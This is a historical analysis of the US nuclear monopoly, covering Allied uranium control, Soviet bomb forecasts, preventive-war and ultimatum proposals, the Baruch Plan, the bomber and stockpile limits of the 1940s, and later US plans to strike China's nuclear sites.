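Groves had more faith in controlling ore. Through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American purchasing agency, he gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. The Allies also tried to keep German stocks out of Soviet hands. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to come under Soviet occupation. Groves also had bombers attack the Oranienburg plant north of Berlin, which had made uranium metal for the German project.

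The Allies' control of uranium ore worked for a while. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It had done little prospecting, and the Czech mine at Jáchymov would not yield much. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project. The project missed its target date by twenty months. The ore shortage must account for part of that delay, along with ruined industry and a target that may never have been realistic. The Allies' control of ore quite possibly delayed the Soviet bomb by as much as the spies hastened it.

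The Allied effort also had gaps. Searching Germany in 1945, Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt that the Allies had missed. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the experimental reactor. Nikolaus Riehl, the leading expert from the Oranienburg plant, went to the Soviet Union and helped set up uranium metal production there. Soviet scientists had also learned from the raid on his old plant that purifying uranium was important.

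Groves had run into the same difficulty during the war, when Kurchatov asked for eight tons each of uranium oxide and uranium salts under Lend-Lease, the American programme of supplies to allies. Groves thought a flat refusal might reveal the American project, so he sent 1,000 pounds of salts and two pounds of uranium metal. Stalin already knew about the project, and the shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments.

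The trust's larger weakness was that it controlled only known uranium deposits. Before the war uranium was used mainly to colour pottery yellow, and few people had looked for it. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and others were found in Central Asia. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in 1951. About half of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it, many as forced labourers. Stalin was willing to spend the extra money that the Western monopoly on ore had added to the price of a Soviet bomb.

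Spying further weakened the ore monopoly by giving the Soviets a bomb design that did not need good ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controlling ore might have been far more effective without those leaks. This is probably true, but the gain should not be added to Holloway's estimate, which already includes the time the Soviets would have lost either working out implosion themselves or separating uranium-235 from poor ore.

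Gordin still thinks it is better to control uranium than information, but he means through international regulation of mining, as Barnard and colleagues proposed in 1946. Such regulation would have required Soviet consent.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American forecasts of how long the monopoly would last ranged from two years to forever. Gordin collects many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and others appear in his talk and in the symposium on his book.

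| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Autumn 1945 | About spring 1948 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely the latter |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
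| CIA | September 1949 | 1951 at the earliest |

People with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly but could not mention it in public. He had also built the plants, and he thought that engineering was the hard part and that Soviet engineers were poor. Physicists who had met their Soviet counterparts before the war thought they could solve the physics. Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, but he did not allow for Stalin's power to strip Eastern Europe of machinery and let civilians go without.

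The forecasters also had almost no information. The West still had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and for two years after Truman abolished the wartime intelligence service in September 1945, no central agency combined what the army, the navy and the State Department knew. Many forecasters said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away, and said the same in 1947 and 1949.

None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for spying. Groves, who knew the most about it, seems to have ignored it. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were therefore in effect predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb without stolen help, and their answer, 1951, matches Holloway's. The match is weak support for Holloway, because people said "five years" so freely, but it suggests that the physicists' reasoning was better than their two-year error implies.

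### How the United States found out

On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test, an American B-29 weather plane on its daily flight between Japan and Alaska recorded unusual radioactivity. It carried filter papers to catch particles from the air, part of a system that Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed the government to set up. More flights followed, and by 10 September the Americans had asked the British to sample the air north of Scotland. The Naval Research Laboratory also analysed radioactive material in rainwater. On 19 September a panel that included Vannevar Bush and Oppenheimer agreed that the particles came from an atomic bomb.

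Truman was reluctant to believe that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The government had already had at least two false alarms, and the CIA was still forecasting 1951 for the first Soviet bomb while evidence of the test was coming in. On 23 September 1949 he announced an "atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union, avoiding the word "bomb".

Stalin had not planned to announce the test. The Soviet Union had just exploded its only bomb, and admitting this could have invited an attack before it built more. Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret if the detection system had not been ready in time. The United States would then have kept planning around a monopoly it no longer had.

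### Britain's bomb

No amount of counterintelligence would have kept Britain from building a bomb. Its government decided to build one in 1941, before the United States did, and its report on how to do so helped persuade Roosevelt to explore the idea. Britain merged its work into the Manhattan Project in 1943. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, cut off the exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. By then British scientists had brought home what they had learned at Los Alamos, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952.

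Even if the Soviet project had taken longer, a strict American monopoly could hardly have outlasted October 1952, when Britain tested its first bomb. To prevent this, the United States would have had to refuse British help during the war, which would have slowed its own bomb and left Britain with a separate project. An ally's bomb was less alarming than a Soviet one, however. If the Soviet project had still been unfinished in 1953, the United States would no longer have been the only country with the bomb, but its main rival would still have had none.

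Britain's slower progress also supports Gordin. Its scientists had learned openly, over years of work, what the Soviet Union received in stolen fragments, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. It had started its postwar project later and spent far less on it. Money, labour and uranium seem to have mattered more than knowledge once a country had the basic facts.

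### Whether two years mattered

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that even a small Soviet gain in time or certainty had large effects because of the Korean War. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter them. Without spies he would have had no bomb in 1950, and the war might have come later or not at all. Gordin also thinks the Soviet test was a major motive for the North Korean attack, though he says the evidence is unclear without the North Korean archives.

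The dates in Holloway's history of the early Cold War are evidence against this. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership instructed Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack. Stalin changed his mind only on 30 January 1950. When Kim came to Moscow that spring, Stalin explained that the Chinese communists, who had just won their civil war, could now give Korea more attention. Stalin also knew how few bombs he had. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until the end of December.

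Holloway concludes, probably rightly, that the Chinese revolution mattered more than the bomb in Stalin's decision to support Kim. If the test had been decisive, Stalin would have had little reason to refuse Kim in September 1949, weeks after it. The bomb may still have made him bolder, since the Soviet Union had built three by January 1950, including the one it tested. But it is hard to believe that he would have refused Kim again without it.

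The Soviet bomb had a clearer effect later that year, when American-led forces advanced into North Korea and China had to decide whether to enter the war. Chinese leaders who opposed intervention feared that the United States would use atomic bombs. Those in favour replied that China's Soviet ally now had the bomb too, which would deter the Americans. If the monopoly had lasted until 1951 or 1952, those in favour could not have made this argument, though they had others. Two more years of monopoly might therefore have shortened the Korean War rather than prevented it.

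A longer monopoly would also have meant a larger American lead when it ended. Bernstein gives the American stockpile as about 170 bombs in 1949, 435 in 1951 and 830 in 1952. In Washington, the Soviet test gave supporters of the hydrogen bomb and of higher military spending a strong new argument. Gordin points out that they had wanted both before the test, so a later test would probably have delayed their success without changing their aims.

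In 1995 Hall defended his spying by suggesting that a longer American monopoly might have led to atomic war, perhaps with bombs falling on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. But Holloway finds that Truman never seriously considered using the bomb in Korea, even after China intervened. American officials saw few good targets there, their NATO allies were strongly opposed, and they worried about the effect in Asia of using the bomb on Asians again. These objections would have applied equally if the Soviet Union had not had the bomb.

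## Plans to threaten or attack the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

Some people in the 1940s thought force could preserve the American monopoly longer than secrecy could. They proposed two different things, an ultimatum and a surprise attack, though histories usually group them together as advocates of preventive war. Under an ultimatum, the United States would have threatened to attack unless Moscow disarmed or accepted international control. This might have worked without a war, but it would have given the Soviet army time to move and the scientists time to hide. A surprise attack would have given Moscow no warning and no chance to give in.

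### Ultimatums

Within weeks of Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist that every country disarm unless it joined a close American alliance, and that this might take one or two short wars. He did not expect it to happen, because of Washington's "respect for international justice". The phrase appears in Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) by the political scientist George Quester. According to Blackwell, Russell would have accepted a one-sided nuclear war to prevent a third world war with nuclear weapons on both sides. He chose the United States as enforcer because he thought it less imperialistic than other powers. This was also the plan's weakness, because Stalin could make the same judgement and conclude that the Americans were bluffing.

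Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, made a milder version of the argument in October 1948. He told his party that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

The bluntest ultimatum from an American official came in August 1950, a year after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and so too late to preserve the American monopoly. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in Boston that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace" (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

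While the monopoly lasted, the nearest thing to a direct threat was probably a joke attributed to James Byrnes, the Secretary of State. At a conference in September 1945, he supposedly told Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov kept stalling. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) repeats the story, which is hearsay. Whatever Byrnes said, it got him nothing. According to Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Molotov deliberately took a hard line at the conference to show that the bomb did not frighten his government.

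### Surprise attack

Groves made the clearest case for attacking a rival's weapons programme. In a January 1946 memorandum on the future army, he argued that a realistic United States would not let any foreign power make or own atomic weapons unless it was a firm and fully trusted ally, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before its programme had advanced far enough to be a threat. He was describing what realism would require, and proposed no date or target. His rule covered every untrusted country, so the United States would have had to enforce it each time a new one tried to make atomic weapons.

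The most famous line urging an attack is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" It comes from his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, so he could not confirm or correct it. The obituary dates the remark to 1950. If that is right, he was recommending an attack on a country that already had a few atomic bombs, and the remark is weak evidence of what he wanted in 1946 or 1948.

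The air force officers' views are better documented, and Gentile collects much of the evidence. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of a US Strategic Bombing Survey report on the air war against Japan, argued in it that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first would count as defence. In 1947 he became head of the Air War College, where he lectured along these lines. In 1950 he recommended a preventive war to an interviewer, and the Air Force chief of staff relieved him of his post for it. Other officers published similar arguments in the Air Force's journal, and one of them proposed one-way bomber missions over the Soviet Union.

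Preventive war also had support outside the Air Force. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who sat on the board that evaluated the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini, advocated an atomic preventive war in a classified memo. In December 1947 the Bikini board reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" and that the United States should revise its idea of what counts as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and sent him the report, telling him that the decision was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained in a covering letter that the bracketed passages would require a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

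Within the government, the idea of a preventive attack got no further than the board's proposal during the monopoly. The proposal was also vaguer than it sounds, because the board was mainly thinking of an enemy who already had atomic weapons and was preparing to use them. A strike at that point might come too late to preserve a monopoly. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

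### The Baruch Plan

The United States made one formal proposal that would have stopped the Soviet bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. He took most of the scheme from the plan by Barnard and colleagues, but added swift and certain penalties for countries that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

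The plan was therefore a demand with a reward and a penalty attached. Unlike Russell's ultimatum, it allowed Moscow to refuse without being attacked, and it would eventually have required the United States to give up its own weapons.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones, and then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. According to the State Department's record of an American planning meeting, the resolution of January 1946 had made the commission accountable on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

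The order of the steps was probably the biggest obstacle to agreement. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories, stop its programme and let foreigners map its industry while the United States still had bombs and the only people who had built any. If the Americans then changed their minds, Moscow would have got nothing in return. The Gromyko order put the same risk on Washington, which would have had to destroy its bombs with only a promise in return. The veto mattered because the United States could count on a majority at the UN in 1946, so Moscow could reasonably see any collective punishment as American.

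A better offer might still have failed. Stalin already had a crash programme and a stolen design, and his state kept far less important things secret than a plutonium plant. American officials were not sure the controls would work either. A 1946 government paper in the State Department's published records found that there was not yet any apparent, realistic inspection system that would ensure that a country able to make bombs did not do so, and that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be a short step from a bomb.

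Officials considered halting bomb manufacture as a gesture of good faith, but production continued. In October 1946 Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Baruch's delegation, analysed an immediate halt. He warned that stopping with great publicity and then starting again would have "a serious adverse effect on international relations", according to *Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture* (2012).

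### Few bombs and fewer bombers

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States could not have carried out the attack that an ultimatum would have threatened. Avey gives the number of bombs, and of aircraft able to carry them, from 1946 on. Battle, a student essay that draws on the standard histories, describes the war plans.

| Year | Bombs | Aircraft able to carry them | Atomic part of the main war plan |
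|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | At most the 46 B-29s modified during the war | Studies only |
| 1946 | 9 | 30 to 35 | Pincher: 17 cities with two thirds of Soviet oil production |
| 1947 | 13 | 30 to 35 | Broiler: 34 bombs on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | 30 to 35 until the middle of the year, then slowly more | Halfmoon: at least 70 bombs |
| 1949 | 170 | Growing, with the first long-range B-36s | Trojan: 147 bombs on 70 cities |

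Battle counts only 22 suitable bombers in 1947, so the figures of 30 to 35 may be too high. Either way, the stockpile was too small for the war plan until 1949, the year the monopoly ended. Broiler had assumed at least 100 bombs. That number was a guess, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the weapons and told hardly anyone how many there were.

The shortage of bombs was partly a choice. In July 1945 the army expected to deliver perhaps seven bombs a month by December, with a sharp rise early in 1946. After Japan surrendered, the work became less urgent and many of the people left. In September 1945 the air staff sent Groves an estimate of the stockpile needed for a future war, but Groves (1945) called the number excessive because he thought each bomb would destroy more than the air staff assumed. Truman then held down military spending for several years. The US government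 could have had many more bombs by 1948 if it had been set on using its monopoly, but it would have had to decide this in 1945 or 1946, when it still hoped to get along with Stalin.

The United States also had to assemble its bombs and get them to their targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could ready two a day. The B-29 could not reach the Soviet Union from America, so it had to fly from Britain, Egypt or Okinawa, where many of the runways were too short or too weak. For some targets in the war plan Broiler, crews would have had to fly one way. The British government would have had to know about and agree to any attack from its bases, so a purely American surprise attack is hard to imagine before the longer-range B-36 arrived.

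The crews also lacked reliable information about their targets. By 1947 the Air Force had a list of some 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but many were no longer worth attacking and others were impossible to find. Its main source was interviews with former soldiers who had fought the Soviet Union, whose memories were often years out of date. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack. On 303 bombing runs, half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet, nearly two miles.

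An American attack meant to prevent a future danger could have lost France and West Germany to the Soviet army within weeks. The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, 30 to 35 of them in Eastern Europe. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten in Europe, and the American forces in Germany amounted to two divisions' worth of occupation troops. A policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Some of these estimates were too high, since many Soviet divisions were under strength, and American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division. Avey thinks the errors do not change the result, and he is probably right because the Soviet advantage was so large.

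### What the Harmon report expected

In May 1949 a committee of officers gave the Joint Chiefs the first systematic estimate of what an American atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues studied the opening phase of Trojan, an attack on 70 urban areas over about 30 days. They assumed that every bomb reached its target and that half fell within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Another study was to examine whether the bombers could reach their targets.

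On these terms the Soviet Union would temporarily lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity. As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured. The oil industry would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short. But the attack would not by itself make the government surrender or seriously weaken its control. For most Soviet people, it would confirm their government's propaganda about foreign powers and increase their will to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would lose strength only later, as its fuel and equipment ran down.

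The committee still called the bomb the only way to do serious damage to the Soviet war effort quickly, and wanted to deliver as many as possible as early as possible if war came. The Joint Chiefs accepted the industrial estimate, but added that selected industries, such as oil, would suffer much more than the average. They called the psychological conclusions informed opinion on a subject nobody could be sure about. That caution is fair because, although the committee had interviewed experts and read about the Soviet character, and bombing had not broken German morale, nobody had ever dropped 100 atomic bombs on a country.

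Trojan was also the wrong plan for preserving a monopoly. It assumed that the Soviet Union or its satellites had started the war, and it targeted the industries that would keep the Soviet army fighting. The report's appendices cover oil, steel, chemicals and rubber, aircraft, machine tools, electric power and railways, but not the Soviet atomic programme. In the summer of 1948 that programme depended on a single production reactor in the Urals, and destroying it would have delayed the Soviet bomb more than destroying any number of refineries. A few conventional bombs might have been enough, if the United States had known where the reactor was and had aircraft that could reach it and return.

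### A worked example for 1948

The number of bombs from the 1948 arsenal that would have hit their targets is roughly the number carried, times the share of bombers that would have reached their targets, times the share of bombs that would have landed close enough.

The United States had 50 atomic bombs in 1948. The best guide to bomber losses is a Pentagon evaluation group's estimate from February 1950, reported by Battle, that Soviet defences would shoot down half the bombers on a daylight raid and a third at night. Assuming that all of those bombers would go down before dropping their bombs overstates how many bombs would be lost, and Soviet defences were probably also weaker in 1948 than in 1950.

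For accuracy, suppose a bomb had to land within a mile (5,280 feet) of its aiming point. Bombing errors roughly follow a bell curve in each direction, so if half the bombs fall within a distance *c* of the aiming point, the share that falls within a distance *r* is 1 − ½^((*r*/*c*)²). The share within a mile is 17 per cent if *c* is 10,100 feet, as in LeMay's test, and 88 per cent if *c* is 3,000 feet, as Harmon and colleagues assumed. A *c* of 5,000 feet, chosen as a middle case, gives 54 per cent.

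| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs carried | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of bombers getting through | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of bombs landing within a mile | 88% | 54% | 17% |
| **Hits from the whole stockpile** | **29** | **18** | **4** |
| Hits from a first wave of 32 bombers | 19 | 11 | 3 |

Broiler assigned seven of its 34 bombs to Moscow and 27 to the other 23 cities, so most misses would have spared a city. Even the favourable case gives fewer than 34 hits, and it assumes both the lower losses of night bombing and an accuracy that crews in 1948 could not achieve by day or night. Halfmoon's first 70 drops could not have been achieved. If damage rose in proportion to the number of hits, the Soviet Union would have lost 4 or 5 per cent of its industry in the middle case, based on the Harmon figures, or somewhat more if crews had attacked the biggest targets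 first.

The last row matters most for a surprise attack, because only the first wave would have been a surprise. Readying 32 bombs would have taken 16 days, and the historian Vojtech Mastny believes Soviet intelligence had a fairly accurate idea at the time of how many bombs the United States had. Bombing Moscow might have destroyed Kurchatov's laboratory, but the reactor in the Urals would have gone on making plutonium.

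The same calculation gives a very different result for the summer of 1949. With 170 bombs and the middle assumptions, about 61 would have hit their targets, enough to wreck most of the main Soviet cities. But a president who waited for that arsenal would have had only a few months to use it before the American monopoly ended, while the CIA was telling him the monopoly would last for years.

### What would have followed a Soviet surrender

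If Stalin had given in to an ultimatum in 1947, American officials would have had to check, year after year, that nobody in the largest country on earth was building a reactor. Time's *The Atomic Age* quotes Groves telling senators that inspectors would have to go "into every man's house" and "nose into everyone's business throughout the world." International ownership, as Barnard and colleagues proposed, would have made this easier, because any private uranium works would have been illegal whatever its purpose. Stalin might have agreed to that under threat of war, but Soviet officials would then have had every reason to cheat, and each suspicious building would have raised the question of war again.

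The rule would also have had to cover other countries. Britain was working on its own bomb from 1947, and France had capable physicists. Groves's rule exempted firm allies, and Russell's exempted members of the American alliance. These exemptions would have made the rule easier to enforce, but it would then have banned nuclear weapons only for America's enemies. Such a ban fails whenever an ally changes sides or a neutral country decides it wants a bomb.

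Even after winning a war, the United States would still have had to enforce its monopoly, and it would also have had to occupy the Soviet Union. The Pincher war plan included a possible invasion after the bombing, but the United States had sent home the forces it would have needed. Quester, quoted by Blackwell, judges that a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. Russell's answer was a world government, which he wanted the war or the threat of it to produce. The generals and admirals had no comparable plan for the following decades.

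### Was the advantage decisive?

In his book, Quester asks why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop others from getting the bomb. People who treat the bomb as a precedent for AI have argued over the same question, because a four-year lead looks enormous. Four years' progress in fighters or tanks would have decided most campaigns of the Second World War. On this view, the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. Quester explains the choice on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

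This view is more plausible than it looks from the stockpile figures alone. The Soviet Union could not bomb America or interrupt American bomb production, so the United States could have kept adding bombs during a war. The American economy was still almost three times as large as the Soviet one in 1949. A threat can also work without being carried out in full, and Stalin had just seen his country lose more than 20 million people in the Second World War. After the first Soviet test in 1949, he is supposed to have said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, "we perhaps would have gotten it 'tested' against ourselves."

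The case against threatening or attacking the Soviet Union rests on the shortage of American bombs and bombers and on the Soviet army's ability to take Western Europe. American leaders also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did, so they thought waiting for a bigger arsenal was safe as well as more decent.

The second case is much stronger when applied to a surprise attack. Before 1949 the United States could have killed a great many people but could not have counted on stopping the Soviet bomb program, let alone winning quickly. Moral restraint explains why so few officials wanted to try, but even a ruthless president would have had too few bombs, bases and maps.

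Whether an ultimatum would have worked is harder to judge, because the outcome would have depended on what Stalin believed. In 1946 the United States had only nine bombs, though Moscow might not have known that. By 1949 it could have backed an ultimatum with real force, but Soviet scientists had nearly finished their own bomb.

### What Soviet leaders feared during the Berlin blockade

The blockade of Berlin is the best evidence of how Stalin behaved under the monopoly. Avey argues that he was more frightened than he let on. Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves, but he told his scientists in private that the bomb would "remove the great danger from us". Gromyko recalled that the General Staff "had their heads in their hands" after Hiroshima and worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to the main cities. On 30 June 1948, six days after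 the full blockade began, the Politburo approved new anti-aircraft forces, mostly to protect Moscow.

Soviet conduct is consistent with this. Stalin began with months of minor harassment to see how the Americans would react. He chose a city deep inside his own zone so that the West would have to make the first military move. He made no preparations for a wider war. Soviet officers could have crippled the airlift by jamming its radars, but they kept helping to manage the air routes and let food and coal reach West Berlin from the Soviet zone. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin accepted defeat and lifted the blockade.

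Avey acknowledges that he has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. He infers it from their general fear of the bomb and from their actions. Soviet leaders had other reasons for caution, including a ruined economy and an opponent that could outproduce them in a long war. Avey finds no sign that the arrival of American B-29s in Britain had any effect, perhaps because the Soviets knew the planes could not carry atomic bombs.

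If his reading is right, it helps the case for deterrence and weakens the case for an ultimatum. Fear of the bomb kept Stalin from starting a war over Berlin, but he still began the blockade because he thought a West German state tied to America threatened Soviet security. He would surely have thought his own bomb just as important to that security. An American threat of attack would have given him a further reason to stall for time and hide the programme, since only a bomb could end such threats. Holloway found that Stalin also feared looking intimidated, and Stalin himself said that his government had given "no grounds for thinking that anything could intimidate us."

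### NSC-68 and the last debates under Eisenhower

After the Soviet test, an attack could no longer save the monopoly, but the United States might still strike while the Soviet arsenal was small. NSC-68, a policy paper that State and Defense Department officials gave Truman in April 1950, considered and rejected such an attack. It predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender and that the Soviet army could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, which is close to what the Harmon report had found. It also argued that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant, and that winning such a war would leave the country morally worse off and no safer. It recommended a large military build-up instead, but allowed for striking first if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

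The paper forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by the middle of 1954. People inclined to preventive war treated this date as a deadline, and the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 made it seem closer. The next month President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that if the arms race became unbearable, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. He was working through the implications of an argument and did not recommend war. In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs went further and suggested that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet thermonuclear arsenal became a serious menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected strongly.

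By then the Air Force could have carried out the kind of attack it could not have carried out in 1948. Eisenhower objected mainly to what would come afterwards. That June he asked a group of senior officers what the civilised world was supposed to do with a starving, ungoverned ruin that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In August he told reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and at the end of the year his administration ruled it out in its basic security policy.

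## Threats and strikes against later nuclear programmes, 1959 to 2007

Less than ten years after Eisenhower rejected preventive war, President Kennedy wondered aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants. Such a raid would have hit a few buildings, whereas the war plans of the 1940s targeted 70 cities. Governments have often considered raids like this but rarely carried them out. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from October 2011, counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear sites. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943, and Israel bombed reactor sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

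### China loses its Soviet helpers

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Avey quotes him as saying in 1956 that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. When the United States placed nuclear weapons on Taiwan in 1958, he felt sure he had been right.

The Soviet Union at first helped China's nuclear programme by supplying a research reactor near Beijing, assisting with plans for a plutonium complex and promising a sample atomic bomb. The arrangement began to break down in June 1959 as the two governments quarrelled, and the Soviet technicians left in 1960. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a history based on declassified American documents, report that Moscow never delivered the bomb or any of the key parts for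 the plutonium complex.

Only Moscow could have used denial in this way, because the United States was giving China nothing it could withhold. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, an American estimate from July 1963 published by the State Department, concluded that China's programme had slowed materially since 1960. Work on plutonium slowed most. Chinese workers had broken ground for a production reactor at Jiuquan in February 1960, but in 1963 it was still years from running. Construction of a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had also begun in 1958, however, and China finished it alone. The plant produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

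Losing Soviet help probably delayed China's first bomb test by at least a year or two, though any figure is a guess. The sample bomb alone might have saved Chinese designers as much work as Fuchs's papers saved Soviet ones. Moscow also lost track of the programme's progress. In October 1963 Kennedy asked Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, when China would have the bomb, and Gromyko said he did not know.

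### American plans for a strike on China

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent civilian officials a list of ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from propaganda and sabotage through a naval blockade to the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon. General LeMay signed the covering letter, but he called open military force unrealistic. China might sign under pressure and then break the treaty, and the United States would have to expect retaliation. He thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in quickly or the conflict escalated.

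Kennedy's government therefore tried to get Soviet help. Bundy raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, without success. In his diary for 21 June, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded talk at a White House meeting of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) notes that the State Department's published version omits this passage. In July Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without one shouted the loudest. He also still hoped to repair relations with Beijing, and could not risk a leak that he had discussed attacking another communist state.

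Taiwan was much keener. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, its security chief and the president's son, proposed sending commandos to the nuclear sites with American transport. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down, and he did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

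Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the first close civilian study of attacking China's nuclear plants in April 1964. He found that American bombers would need too many flights and that the CIA had no suitable agents in China. A hundred saboteurs from Taiwan could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely. Even a successful attack would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

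Johnson also thought the danger was smaller than Kennedy had feared. He expected Beijing to stay cautious because American bombers would be able to reach China's few weapons, which could not reach the United States. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected in December 1964 that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had undervalued the effect of a strike on other countries that might want the bomb. He had a point there, since India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

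The intelligence was worse than either man knew. Analysts mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. They also thought the Lanzhou plant was far too small to make bomb-grade uranium. Johnson called it "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" when it was already making some. He thought saboteurs might be able to destroy Baotou, but that attacking Lanzhou and other sites at nearly the same time would be much harder. Sabotaging Baotou alone, the easiest operation, would therefore have left Lanzhou free to make the uranium for China's first bomb.

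Johnson's estimate implies that finding and destroying every important plant in the spring of 1964 would have delayed China's first test until 1968 or 1969. By September it was probably too late for an attack to cause even that delay, because Chinese workers had assembled a complete device, with its uranium core, on 19 August. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". He was campaigning for election on a peace platform and wanted no war with China over Vietnam. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its bomb on 16 October, while American analysts were still saying that a test might be six to eight months away.

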